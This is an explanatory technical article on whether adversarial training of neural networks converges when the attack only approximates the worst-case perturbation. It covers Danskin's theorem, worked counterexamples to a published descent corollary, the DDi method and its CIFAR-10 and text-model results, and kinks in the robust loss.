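# Convergence of adversarial training when the attack only approximates the worst case

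## What problem does adversarial training solve, and what would count as convergence?

Adversarial training is a way to make a machine-learning model resistant to small, deliberately chosen changes in its inputs. Most work on it concerns image classifiers, neural networks that take in pixel values and return a label such as "cat" or "truck". More than a decade ago, researchers found that they could make such a network mislabel a picture by changing its pixels too slightly for a person to notice. The altered picture is called an adversarial example. Even accurate models have this weakness. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) describes a standard network that correctly labels 94.78% of ordinary test images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Its accuracy drops to 0% when an attacker may shift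 every pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range.

Adversarial training defends a model by alternately attacking it and training it on the altered pictures. The attack has to run again after every training step because the attacker tailors each picture to a particular model, and each step changes the model.

### The min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the alternation down as a single optimization problem. Take one training example, an input x with its correct label. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and δ for the perturbation that the attacker adds to x. The attacker must choose δ from a set S, usually a box in which no coordinate of δ exceeds a radius ε in size. The loss g(θ, δ) is a number that grows as the model's answer on x + δ gets worse. The robust loss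 is the worst the attacker can do:

φ(θ) = max g(θ, δ) over all δ in S,

and training looks for the θ that makes φ(θ) small. With many training examples, each has its own perturbation and φ is the average of the separate maxima. The attacker's search for δ is the inner maximization, and the search for θ is the outer minimization.

The formulation is attractive because a value of φ(θ) close to zero guarantees that no allowed perturbation can cause a large loss on those examples, whatever algorithm the attacker runs. This guarantee depends on the true maximum, but an attack may find only a smaller loss, so it gives a lower bound on φ. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a failed attack may mean that the model is robust, or that the search missed a better perturbation.

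For very simple models, a formula gives the maximum. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, study logistic regression, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of the input coordinates. The best attack shifts each coordinate by ε, using the sign of its weight to choose the direction that increases the loss. No such formula exists for neural networks in general, because of the shape of their loss. A function is concave if the straight line between any two points on its graph never rises above the graph, like a dome, and convex if the line never falls below it, like a bowl. If a point on a concave function is higher than everything near it, it is the highest of all, and the same holds for the lowest point of a convex function. The loss of a neural network is in general neither concave in δ nor convex in θ, so the search for the maximum over δ and the search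 for the minimum over θ can both stop at a point that is only the best nearby.

### How the attacks work

Both standard attacks use the gradient, the list of a function's partial derivatives, which points in the direction of steepest increase. The gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation is written ∇_δ g. If the attacker may move each coordinate by at most α, then to first order the loss rises most when every coordinate moves by the full α in the direction that increases the loss, however slight the slope. Maini, Wong and Kolter (2020) derive the signed step of both attacks this way in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*.

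The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one such step, as large as the box allows:

δ = ε · sign(∇_δ g(θ, 0)).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, clips every coordinate back to the range from −ε to ε:

δ_(k+1) = clip(δ_k + α · sign(∇_δ g(θ, δ_k))).

The "projected" in projected gradient descent (PGD) refers to clipping, which moves δ to the nearest point of the box. The method is called "descent" by convention, since raising the loss is the same as lowering its negative. FGSM would find the exact maximum if the loss were linear in δ across the whole box. Mądry and colleagues observe that for small ε the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD give similar results. For larger ε, they found that networks trained on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD.

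### The training loop

One pass of the loop goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of training examples.
2. For each example, pick a random starting perturbation in S and run K attack steps with θ held fixed. Call the endpoint δ̂.
3. Freeze δ̂. From here on it counts as a constant, as if the perturbed input had come with the dataset.
4. Compute the gradient of the batch's average loss with respect to θ at the perturbed inputs, and take a step against it: θ ← θ − η ∇_θ g(θ, δ̂), where η is the learning rate.
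5. Go back to step 1 with the new θ.

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used K = 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, on a 0–255 pixel scale. They ran one attack per example in each pass through the data, reasoning that the next pass would use a new random start anyway. The attack accounts for most of the computation because each step needs its own gradient computation. This is why there is interest in setting K = 1, as in the variant Fast-AT.

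### Why this is not gradient descent on the robust loss

The training loop follows the negative gradient of g with δ̂ held fixed, whereas gradient descent on φ would follow the negative gradient of φ. Danskin's theorem, a classical result about functions defined as a maximum, guarantees that the two gradients are equal when δ̂ is the only exact maximizer and g has a continuous gradient in θ. Maini and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not strictly apply to adversarial training, because PGD does not solve the inner problem exactly.

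The attack stops before it reaches the worst case. *Distributed Adversarial Training to Robustify Deep Neural Networks at Scale* (2022) points out that reaching the exact maximum would take infinitely many iterations, so its convergence analysis includes an error term. Mądry and colleagues trained their larger CIFAR-10 network against seven-step PGD. Its accuracy on test images was 50.0% under that same attack and 45.8% when the attack ran for twenty steps, so the extra steps found adversarial examples that the training attack missed.

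More time does not always help, because the attack can also stop at a point that is not a maximum. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang et al., 2023) gives an example with a single parameter: g(θ, δ) = max(θδ, 0)², with δ between −1 and 1. This is the squared loss of a one-unit network on the data point (0, 0). At θ = 1 the worst perturbation is δ = 1, with loss 1. The worst-case loss is φ(θ) = θ² for every θ, so training should move θ toward 0. But the loss is flat at δ = 0, and an attack that stops there gives a loss of 0 and a θ-gradient of 0, so θ does not change. FGSM starts from the unperturbed input and returns this point at every step, which leaves θ at 1. PGD with random starts does better. It gets stuck on the flat part if it starts in the left half of the interval, but from the right half it climbs to δ = 1 if it has enough steps, and the next update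 then moves θ toward 0.

The loop also ignores the fact that the attack's answer depends on θ. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting and Advancing Fast Adversarial Training Through the Lens of Bi-Level Optimization*, write out the full derivative by the chain rule:

d/dθ g(θ, δ̂(θ)) = ∇_θ g + (dδ̂/dθ)ᵀ ∇_δ g.

The second term measures how the loss changes because the attack would respond differently to a slightly different model. Freezing δ̂ drops this term. That makes no difference at an exact maximum inside the box, where ∇_δ g is zero, but ∇_δ g may not be zero if the attack stops before reaching the maximum. Qiu, Khanduri and Liu (2026), in *Lower-Level Agnostic Bilevel Optimization*, propose a way to estimate the missing term even when the attack is a black box. They change one parameter, run the attack again, and measure how far the perturbation moves. This requires a new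 attack for every parameter they update, which takes a lot of computation for a large network.

When a sign-based PGD attack begins from a fixed start, a small change in θ usually leaves every sign in the updates unchanged, so δ̂ stays constant until a sign flips, and then it jumps. The missing term is therefore zero almost everywhere, and training follows the true gradient of the loss that the attack reaches. That loss differs from φ and has discontinuities. Zhang and colleagues also say that the sign operation makes Fast-AT hard to analyse, and they interpret the method as solving a linearized problem instead of the original one.

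*Super-efficiency of automatic differentiation for functions defined as a minimum* (Ablin, Peyré and Moreau, 2020) bounds the error from freezing when the inner problem is well behaved. The bound uses smoothness, a property that recurs throughout the theory. A function is smooth if its gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple, called the smoothness constant, of the distance moved. For example, t² is smooth with constant 2 because its slope is 2t, but |t| is not smooth because its slope jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Under smoothness, the error of the frozen gradient is at most a constant times the distance from the attack's endpoint to the exact optimizer. Differentiating through the solver can give a smaller error, close to the square of the frozen gradient's error. Both results assume a single optimizer in the interior of the allowed set, but an attack on a neural network often ends at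 the edge of the box, and the loss may have many peaks.

### Three measures of a shortfall

Convergence theorems need to specify how inexact an attack may be, and they measure this in different ways. The value gap τ is the difference between the maximum loss and the loss the attack reached, φ(θ) − g(θ, δ̂) for a single example. *Amata* (2020) instead uses the distance between δ̂ and a true maximizer in its convergence proof. *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2019) measures how far δ̂ is from first-order stationarity. Its measure, FOSC, is the largest gain anywhere in S predicted by the loss's linear approximation at δ̂, so it is zero when no move within S would increase the loss to first order. FOSC is more practical because it can be computed from δ̂ and the gradient there, whereas the other two measures require knowing the maximum.

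The measures can disagree widely. For example, the loss over a single perturbation coordinate δ between −1 and 1 might rise to a local maximum of 1 at δ = −0.5, dip, and then rise to its global maximum of 3 at δ = 0.6. An attack that starts at δ = −0.8 and takes small steps climbs to the local maximum and stays there, because the loss falls on both sides. The slope there is zero, so FOSC is zero and the attack passes the stationarity test, but the value gap is 2. The attack has reached only a third of the maximum loss, and the loss nearby doesn't reveal the higher peak.

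If the low hill is 2.99 high instead, the same endpoint has a value gap of only 0.01 but is still 1.1 away from the maximizer. Neural networks may often look like this. Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. In their experiments, the endpoints were about as far apart as random points in the box. The clustered losses are encouraging but indirect evidence that the value gap is small, because restarts only show how the peaks PGD finds compare with one another. The researchers concede that a much higher, isolated peak could exist.

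If g is concave in δ, the value gap is never larger than FOSC. If g is strongly concave with constant μ, meaning that it curves downward at least as much as a quadratic of curvature μ, there is only one maximizer, and the squared distance to it is at most 2τ/μ. A small FOSC then makes all three measures small. Wang and colleagues assume strong concavity within the box, which rules out the two-peaked curve.

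### Four meanings of "convergence"

Sometimes "convergence" refers to the attack alone. PGD's loss typically rises and levels off within a few steps, and one may then say that the attack has converged. This concerns a single θ, so it doesn't show where training is going, and it shows little about the model. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares two adversarially trained networks whose average loss curves under attacks of radius 0.1 were almost identical, ending 0.052 apart, while their accuracies under attacks of radius 0.2 differed by nearly 60 percentage points. The difference in radius makes the contrast less stark than it would be if both measurements used the same attack.

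Convergence can also mean that the parameters settle, with θ changing less and less. This is neither necessary nor sufficient for success. In the one-parameter example above, FGSM training settles immediately at the wrong value. In the logistic regression that Feng and Paudice analyse, when a flat boundary can separate the classes under every allowed perturbation, the robust loss tends to zero even though the weights grow without bound, roughly as the logarithm of the number of steps, and only the direction of the weight vector converges.

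For neural networks, the main question is whether θ approaches a stationary point of φ. If φ were smooth, this would be a point where the gradient is zero. But a maximum of smooth functions can have kinks. For example, the larger of θ and −θ is |θ|, which has no gradient at zero. Stationarity is therefore defined with Clarke subgradients. The subgradients at a point are the limits of gradients at nearby points, together with all weighted averages of those limits. The slopes of |θ| on either side of zero are −1 and 1, so every number from −1 to 1 is a subgradient at zero. A point is stationary when zero is one of its subgradients. Such a point may be a minimum, but it can also be a maximum, as θ = 0 is for −|θ|.

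The most ambitious meaning is that φ(θ) approaches its lowest possible value. When φ is convex, every stationary point is a minimum, so the last two meanings coincide. This equivalence isn't guaranteed for neural networks. Even when φ is convex and every step uses the exact worst perturbation, progress can be slow. Feng and Paudice prove that for any radius and any number of steps, there is a dataset on which gradient descent with a constant step size is still above the minimum after that many steps, by an amount that depends only on the radius.

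A model can converge in any of these senses and still not be robust on new data. The lowest possible φ may be high. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up giving every image the same label. Even a low φ doesn't guarantee robustness on new examples, because φ is an average over training examples. The larger CIFAR-10 network's loss on attacked training images fell steadily, yet it mislabelled more than half of the test images under the twenty-step attack. Accuracy under known attacks is also only an upper bound on true robustness, as Salvatore and colleagues note.

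## Does a gradient step at the exact worst-case input lower the robust loss?

Suppose an attack always finds the worst perturbation, and training steps against the gradient ∇_θ g at that perturbation. For most values of θ, a small enough step lowers the robust loss φ. The step can fail where several perturbations tie for the worst, and near such a tie a step of ordinary size can fail too. Mądry and colleagues gave a short proof that the step always works, and researchers generally accepted it until Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues published a counterexample in *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (2023).

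### Danskin's theorem

The proof rests on Danskin's theorem, which dates from 1966. The theorem has three conditions.

- The set S is non-empty and compact, which for a set of perturbations means closed and bounded. The usual box qualifies.
- The loss g is continuous, and for each fixed δ it is differentiable in θ.
- The gradient ∇_θ g is continuous in θ and δ together.

Under these conditions φ has a slope in every direction, even at a kink. The slope along a direction h is the directional derivative

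φ′(θ; h) = lim [φ(θ + th) − φ(θ)] / t, as t shrinks to zero through positive values.

The slopes along h and −h are separate quantities because t stays positive. They are negatives of each other when the function is differentiable, but for |θ| at zero both are 1, since the function rises whichever way θ moves.

Let S*(θ) be the set of maximizers, the perturbations in S that reach the maximum loss at θ. Danskin's formula is

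φ′(θ; h) = max of h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ) over all δ in S*(θ).

The dot product h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ) is the rate at which the loss at a fixed δ changes as θ moves along h. This rate can differ between maximizers, and φ changes at the highest of these rates.

To bound the slope of φ from below, let δ* be any maximizer at θ. Then φ(θ + th) is at least g(θ + th, δ*), because φ is a maximum over all perturbations, so the slope of φ is at least the rate for δ*. For the upper bound, let δ_t be a maximizer at θ + th. Then φ(θ + th) − φ(θ) is at most g(θ + th, δ_t) − g(θ, δ_t), which is t times the rate for δ_t at some point between θ and θ + th. Because S is compact, some sequence of the δ_t converges to a limit in S as t shrinks to 0, and by continuity this limit is a maximizer at θ. The slope of φ is therefore at most the highest rate among the maximizers at θ.

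When there is only one maximizer δ*, the formula reduces to h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ*) for every h, so φ is differentiable with gradient ∇_θ g(θ, δ*). The slope of φ in the negative gradient direction is minus the gradient's squared length, so every sufficiently small training step lowers φ unless the gradient is zero.

People often quote the theorem without its condition on the number of maximizers. For instance, Maini and colleagues describe it as an equality between the gradient of a maximum and the gradient "evaluated at the optimum", which implies that there is always only one maximizer.

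### The error in the corollary

In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues state the theorem correctly, including the single-maximizer case. They then draw the corollary that, for any maximizer δ̄, −∇_θ g(θ, δ̄) is a descent direction for φ as long as it is nonzero. Unlike the single-maximizer case, the corollary doesn't require δ̄ to be the only maximizer.

Their proof sets h = ∇_θ g(θ, δ̄), with a plus sign. Since δ̄ is one of the maximizers in Danskin's formula, φ′(θ; h) is at least the squared length of h, which is positive. They conclude that the gradient gives a descent direction.

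The inequality is correct, but it shows that φ rises along h, and training moves along −h. At a kink, φ can rise both ways. Danskin's formula for the direction that training takes is

φ′(θ; −h) = max of −h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ) over all δ in S*(θ).

Here δ̄ contributes minus the squared length of h, which is negative. But another maximizer may contribute a positive number, and the formula takes the largest contribution. Knowing one maximizer therefore gives only a lower bound on the slope, and a proof of descent needs an upper bound. The corollary becomes true if we also require h · ∇_θ g(θ, δ) to be positive for every maximizer δ, which means that the gradient used in training makes an acute angle with the gradient at each tied perturbation.

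The same argument works when the inner problem is a minimization. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019), which studies adversarial inputs alongside tampered models, applies Danskin's theorem to the smallest loss over a set of inputs. For a minimum, the directional derivative is the lowest rate of change among the minimizers. Any one minimizer gives an upper bound on that derivative, so stepping against its gradient lowers the minimum even when there are ties. Ties are therefore not a problem for an attacker who minimizes the loss over both the input and the parameters, though they can be for a defender who wants to lower a maximum.

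Cevher (2023), in *Mathematics of Data*, a lecture course at the Swiss university EPFL, marks the corollary "proven wrong" and gives the counterexample g(θ, δ) = θδ, where δ lies between −1 and 1. The maximum over δ is φ(θ) = |θ|. At θ = 0 the loss is zero for every δ, so every δ is a maximizer. The gradient with respect to θ at δ = 1 is 1, and stepping against it moves θ to the left, where φ is higher. In this example θ = 0 is already the minimum, so no step could have lowered φ. With a second parameter, the same failure can occur at a point where a different step would lower φ.

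### A step that raises the loss for every learning rate

Let θ have two coordinates, θ₁ and θ₂, let δ again lie between −1 and 1, and let

g(θ, δ) = δθ₁ + θ₂/2.

The attacker maximizes the loss by giving δ the sign of θ₁, so φ(θ) = |θ₁| + θ₂/2. At θ = (0, 0), every δ gives zero loss and is therefore a maximizer.

Suppose the attack returns δ = 1, which is an exact solution of the inner problem. The θ-gradient there is (1, 1/2), so a training step with learning rate η moves θ to (−η, −η/2). The loss at δ = 1 falls to −1.25η, but the loss at δ = −1 is now η − η/4 = 0.75η, so φ rises from 0 to 0.75η. A smaller learning rate doesn't prevent this, because φ rises for every positive η. Yet (0, 0) is not a minimum, since moving along (0, −1) lowers φ by half the distance moved.

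All of this follows from the theorem. Along (1, 1/2), the slope of φ is the maximum over δ of δ + 1/4, which is 1.25. Along (−1, −1/2), it is the maximum over δ of −δ − 1/4, which is 0.75. The corollary's proof bounds the first slope, but its conclusion is about the second.

Whether the step lowers φ depends on which maximizer is used. Stepping against the gradient at δ changes φ by (|δ| − 1/4)η, which lowers φ when |δ| is below 1/4 and raises it when |δ| is above 1/4. At this θ the loss doesn't depend on δ, so PGD stays wherever it starts. With a uniformly random start, the step raises φ with probability 3/4, and φ rises by η/4 on average.

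The loss in this example is linear and has no lower bound, but a standard classifier behaves the same way. An example is logistic regression with weights θ on a single data point (0, 1/2) from the negative class, where the attacker can shift only the first input coordinate, by at most 1. The loss is log(1 + e^z), where z = δθ₁ + θ₂/2. This loss increases with z, so the maximizers are the same as before. The gradient at θ = (0, 0) points in the same direction as before and is half as long, so the robust loss again rises after every gradient step at δ = 1.

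Latorre and colleagues also show, with their own counterexample, that a gradient step computed at an optimal adversarial example can increase the robust loss, whatever the learning rate.

### Are ties too rare to matter?

A good reply to these examples is that φ is differentiable almost everywhere. Under Danskin's conditions, φ is locally Lipschitz, meaning that within any small region it changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. By Rademacher's theorem, the points where such a function is not differentiable form a set of measure zero, so a point drawn at random from a region has probability zero of being one of them. In the two-parameter example, this set is the line θ₁ = 0.

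The corollary holds at any θ where φ is differentiable. Let δ* be any exact maximizer at θ. The function g(·, δ*) never exceeds φ and equals it at θ. If their gradients at θ differed, g(·, δ*) would exceed φ at some point near θ, so the gradients must be equal. This is true of every maximizer, so if there are several, their θ-gradients all agree. A tie causes a kink in φ only when g has different θ-gradients at the tied perturbations.

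So for almost every θ, the exact worst-case gradient is the gradient of φ, and a sufficiently small step against it lowers φ. But how small the step must be depends on the distance to the nearest kink, and people choose the learning rate without knowing that distance.

In the example, if θ starts at (a, 0) with a small positive a, the only maximizer is δ = 1, and φ is differentiable with gradient (1, 1/2). A step with learning rate η moves θ₁ to a − η. If η is at most a, θ₁ doesn't cross zero and φ falls by 1.25η. If η is larger, θ₁ crosses zero to the side where δ = −1 is the worst perturbation, and φ changes by 0.75η − 2a, which is an increase when a is less than 3η/8. With η = 0.1, the step raises the loss from any starting point within 0.0375 of the kink. The step therefore fails throughout a strip 0.75η wide around the line of exact ties, and the strip, unlike the line, has positive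 probability.

A similar calculation works for any two competing perturbations. Suppose the worst perturbation has θ-gradient u, the runner-up has θ-gradient v, and the gap between their losses is Δ. A step −ηu changes the runner-up's loss by about −η(u · v). If u · v is negative, the runner-up's loss rises, and it exceeds the old maximum once η is larger than Δ / |u · v|. In the example, the gap is 2a and u · v is −0.75, so the threshold is the same as before. A step is therefore risky when the gap is small relative to the learning rate and the gradients point in opposing directions.

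#### Near-ties in real networks

Small gaps seem to be common. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD, the endpoints were far apart but their losses were nearly equal. Cevher reports the same pattern in *Challenges in Robust Machine Learning* and takes this to mean that optimized perturbations are typically not unique.

The clustering of losses makes near-ties plausible, but it doesn't determine the directions of the gradients u and v. Perturbations that are far apart in input space can still have similar gradients in parameter space. For example, two very different perturbations of a cat picture may both push the network toward "dog", and a parameter change that raises the score for "cat" would lower the loss at both. In the two-parameter example, the gradients agree in θ₂ and conflict in θ₁. If the agreement outweighs the conflict in real networks, u · v is positive and a near-tie does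 no harm.

Averaging over examples also helps. When φ is an average over a batch, its slope is the average of the slopes for the separate examples, and only the tied examples can spoil it. Let ḡ be the average gradient that training uses, p the fraction of examples with exact ties, and D the largest distance between the θ-gradients of two tied perturbations of the same example. Danskin's formula then gives

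φ′(θ; −ḡ) ≤ −‖ḡ‖² + pD‖ḡ‖,

where ‖ḡ‖ is the length of ḡ. The step is a descent direction whenever pD is less than ‖ḡ‖. If one example in a hundred has a tie and D is ten times ‖ḡ‖, the product is a tenth of ‖ḡ‖ and the step is safe. The protection weakens as training approaches a stationary point, because ‖ḡ‖ may shrink there while D need not.

#### Kinks inside the network

Danskin's theorem also requires a continuous θ-gradient, which many networks lack because they use ReLUs. A ReLU outputs t when t is positive and 0 otherwise, so its slope jumps at t = 0. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the discontinuities have measure zero, so training will never encounter them.

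That would be convincing if θ and δ were both random. But the attacker chooses δ, and a maximum often sits exactly on a kink. For example, let

g(θ, δ) = 1 − |δ − θ| − θ/2,

with θ and δ between −1 and 1. One can build the absolute value from two ReLUs. The only maximizer is δ = θ, at the tip of the peak, so φ(θ) = 1 − θ/2 and training should increase θ. If the attack stops slightly to the right of the tip, however, the θ-gradient is +1/2 and the step decreases θ, which raises φ. If it stops slightly to the left, the gradient is −3/2 and the step goes the right way, three times too far. The attack can be as close to the maximizer as one likes and the gradient is still wrong. This happens at every θ inside the interval, with a single maximizer throughout, so it has nothing to do with rare ties. Smooth activation functions rule it out. They round off the tip, and an attack that comes close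 enough to the maximizer then gets nearly the right gradient.

#### Local maxima and the falling training loss

In their appendix, Mądry and colleagues also address attacks that reach only a local maximum. They shrink S to a subset S′ in which this local maximum is the highest point, and apply the corollary there. If the loss is smooth and has a unique maximizer in S′, the step lowers the worst loss within S′. But this is only a lower bound on φ, which can rise while the bound falls. The subset also depends on where the attack ended, so successive training steps may lower different functions.

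Their experimental evidence is that the training loss on adversarial examples fell steadily on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. This is good evidence that training makes progress against the attack, but weaker evidence about single steps, because the loss can fall over thousands of steps even if many of them raise φ. The CIFAR-10 loss also dropped sharply each time they reduced the learning rate. This would happen if the model was jumping back and forth across kinks, since smaller steps mean smaller jumps. It would also happen because training batches are chosen randomly, so we can't tell from the curve which explanation is right.

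In the two-parameter example, the robust loss falls over time even though some steps raise it. Training starts at θ = (0.03, 0) with η = 0.1. The first coordinate alternates between 0.03 and −0.07, while the second falls by 0.05 per step. The robust loss goes from 0.03 to 0.045, then to −0.02, −0.005 and −0.07. The steps alternately raise it by 0.015 and lower it by 0.065, so it falls by 0.05 over each pair. Neither training nor a convergence proof therefore needs every step to lower the loss.

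### Combining several worst-case perturbations

Danskin's theorem also shows how to find a descent direction at a tie. Latorre and colleagues turn this into a training method, Danskin's Descent Direction (DDi). It collects θ-gradients at several perturbations and steps against the shortest vector in their convex hull, the set of all their weighted averages.

Let v* be the shortest vector in the hull. Every vector v in the hull satisfies v · v* ≥ ‖v*‖², since otherwise moving slightly from v* toward v would give a shorter vector in the hull. If the hull contains the gradients at all the maximizers, the slope of φ along −v* is therefore at most −‖v*‖². If v* is nonzero, this slope is negative, and −v*/‖v*‖ is the unit direction in which φ falls fastest. If v* is zero, some weighted average of the gradients is zero, so zero is a Clarke subgradient and θ is already stationary.

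At the tie in the two-parameter example, the gradients are (δ, 1/2) for δ between −1 and 1. Their hull is a horizontal segment whose shortest vector is (0, 1/2), so DDi would step along (0, −1), which lowers φ. The two perturbations δ = 1 and δ = −1 are enough to find this direction. But if the attacks returned δ = 1 and δ = 0.5, the shortest vector in the hull would be (0.5, 0.5), and stepping against it would still raise φ. DDi's guarantee depends on finding perturbations that represent all the conflicting gradient directions, which is harder than finding one worst case. It also takes more computation, since each extra perturbation needs its own attack and its own θ-gradient.

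In the example, plain gradient steps near the kink lower φ by 0.25η per step on average, as the alternating sequence showed. A step of −η(0, 1/2), which uses the shortest vector, also lowers φ by 0.25η, so the shortest vector makes the descent steady but no faster. If we rescale every step to length η, the shortest vector lowers φ by 0.5η per step, while plain steps lower it by only about 0.22η on average, because most of their movement is back and forth across the kink.

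#### The test on CIFAR-10

Latorre and colleagues compared DDi with PGD training on a synthetic problem with two parameters, where DDi gave better directions, and then on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image classifier. For the main comparison, they kept to a setting that the theory covers by using smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs and leaving out BatchNorm. BatchNorm rescales a network's internal signals using their mean and spread across the batch, so the loss on one picture depends on the others. Over 200 epochs (passes through the data), robust accuracy rose faster early on with DDi than with PGD, and training was more stable.

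They also ran an ablation, an experiment that changes one ingredient at a time to see which matter. Cevher describes four configurations, each trained with both methods: the setting covered by theory, one with ReLUs, one with ReLUs and BatchNorm, and one with ReLUs and momentum, which carries part of each update into the next. PGD training still performed better on networks with both ReLUs and BatchNorm, the usual choice in practice. Latorre and colleagues report this as a limitation and say current theory can't explain it.

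We would expect the early gain if bad directions slow ordinary adversarial training in the smooth setting. The result with ReLUs and BatchNorm is evidence against such directions being the main obstacle in practice. Cevher, a co-author of the DDi paper, tells students that the lack of descent "does not seem to matter" in practice. Rare conflicts between gradients, averaging over a batch, and harmless jumps across kinks could each explain this, but the CIFAR-10 experiments don't distinguish between these explanations.

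#### A later test on text

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024), also co-authored by Cevher, gives a further reason for caution about DDi's gains. The researchers trained language models to classify text, using DDi and other methods, and attacked them with programs that alter words or letters. On film reviews from the Rotten Tomatoes dataset, DDi appeared to triple the accuracy under attack. But the DDi model had also become extremely overconfident, giving its chosen label a probability of nearly 100% on almost every review. The researchers traced this overconfidence to gradient normalization, the part of the DDi algorithm that rescales each update to a fixed length.

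They then added gradient normalization to ordinary training and to PGD training. In a separate test, they trained a model the ordinary way, then inflated its confidence by multiplying its class scores by a large constant, which can't change the label it chooses. The results below are for DeBERTa, a widely used language model, under TextFooler, an attack that changes words.

| Training method | Accuracy without attack (%) | Average confidence without attack (%) | Accuracy under TextFooler (%) |
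|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.96 | 97.08 | 17.82 |
| PGD | 88.24 | 97.56 | 19.92 |
| DDi | 87.90 | 99.97 | 56.54 |
| Ordinary, with gradient normalization | 88.56 | 99.96 | 47.22 |
| PGD, with gradient normalization | 88.59 | 99.96 | 58.02 |
| Ordinary, confidence inflated after training | 88.96 | 99.98 | 54.35 |

PGD training with normalization did slightly better than DDi, although it uses no convex hull. A model whose scores were only multiplied by a constant came within about two points of DDi, though it is exactly as vulnerable as the ordinary model. The attack fails more often against an overconfident model because it searches by measuring how much each change affects the model's confidence, which hardly moves. When Raina and colleagues restored the confidence to normal levels before attacking, most of the apparent robustness disappeared.

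On these text models, nearly all of DDi's advantage came from the length of its steps rather than their direction. This may not hold on CIFAR-10, where the data, networks and attacks differ, but it does mean that a fair test of descent directions should give both methods the same step length. The test should also check that the attack still works on the trained model, because a higher robust accuracy under DDi could otherwise come from a weaker attack.

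## Why does the robust loss have kinks, and how do they affect training?

The robust loss φ of a neural network has kinks for two reasons. First, the slope of φ can jump when a different perturbation becomes the worst, as in the examples of ties above, even if the network is smooth. Second, a network built from ReLUs has a kinked loss even without an attack. Smooth activation functions remove the kinks that come from the network but not those that come from the attack.

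The two kinds of kink also differ in shape. Danskin's formula takes the highest rate among the tied perturbations, so if g is smooth, the slope of φ can only jump upward as θ moves along a line through a tie, which makes a V-shaped valley like that of |θ|. A ReLU can bend the loss either way, because the next layer may multiply its output by a negative weight. For example, the slope of −max(θ, 0) drops from 0 to −1 at θ = 0. Valleys matter more for training, since a minimum can lie at the bottom of one, with steep slopes on both sides.

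### A kink in one dimension

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate the attack's kinks with one parameter θ and one input x = 1. The loss is log(1 + exp(θx)), the logistic loss for a point in the negative class. The attacker can move x anywhere between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. If θ is positive, a larger x gives a larger loss, so the worst input is 1 + ε. If θ is negative, the worst input is 1 − ε. The robust loss is therefore

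φ(θ) = log(1 + exp((1 + ε)θ)) for θ ≥ 0,

φ(θ) = log(1 + exp((1 − ε)θ)) for θ ≤ 0.

At θ = 0 the slope jumps by ε, from (1 − ε)/2 on the left to (1 + ε)/2 on the right, so a larger radius makes a sharper kink.

With ε = 0.6, the slopes are 0.2 and 0.8. Both are positive, so φ keeps falling as θ moves left through the kink. Gradient descent from a positive θ crosses the kink once and keeps moving left, and the gradient tends to zero as θ becomes more negative.

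With ε = 1.2, the slopes are −0.1 and 1.1, and the minimum is at the kink. The attacker can now change the sign of x, so the model does best by setting θ = 0 and ignoring its input. Liu and colleagues prove that setting every weight to zero is also optimal for linear classifiers with three or more classes once ε is large enough.

The gradient doesn't shrink near this minimum. Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and θ is just to the right of zero. The next step moves θ about 0.11 to the left, and about eleven steps of 0.01 then bring it back. This cycle repeats indefinitely, and the gradient's norm stays above 0.1 throughout. Yet the loss stays within about 0.011 of its minimum, and a learning rate of 0.01 would keep it within about 0.0011.

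### How far can the gradient jump?

For general models, Liu and colleagues assume that g is smooth in θ, with smoothness constant β. They also assume that the θ-gradient changes by at most L times the distance that the input moves. They then prove

‖∇φ(θ₁) − ∇φ(θ₂)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εL,

where ∇φ stands for any subgradient if φ has a kink.

The proof bounds the change in the gradient between θ₁ and θ₂ in two steps. Moving from θ₁ to θ₂ while keeping the worst perturbation for θ₁ changes the gradient by at most β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖. Switching to the worst perturbation for θ₂ then changes it by at most another 2εL, because two perturbations in S are at most 2ε apart. The first term shrinks to zero as θ₁ and θ₂ approach each other, but the second stays at 2εL.

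In the one-parameter example, the θ-gradient at θ = 0 is half the input, so L is 1/2 there. This makes 2εL equal to ε, which is the size of the jump. For ReLU networks, Liu and colleagues add two constants to the bound to account for the network's own kinks.

The bound limits the size of a jump but doesn't show that a jump occurs. Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, point out that the bound doesn't account for how the worst perturbation depends on θ. If that perturbation moves at most C times as far as θ does, the second step in the proof adds only CL‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, so the robust loss is smooth with constant β + CL.

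#### The shape of the perturbation set

Kanai and colleagues show that the shape of S affects where kinks appear. For a linear classifier with two classes, if S is a box, the worst perturbation depends only on the signs of the weights, so it jumps to another corner when a weight changes sign. The robust loss therefore has kinks wherever a weight is zero. If S is a ball, which limits the perturbation's Euclidean length to ε, the worst perturbation for the same classifier lies along the weight vector and turns gradually with it, so the only kink is where all the weights are zero.

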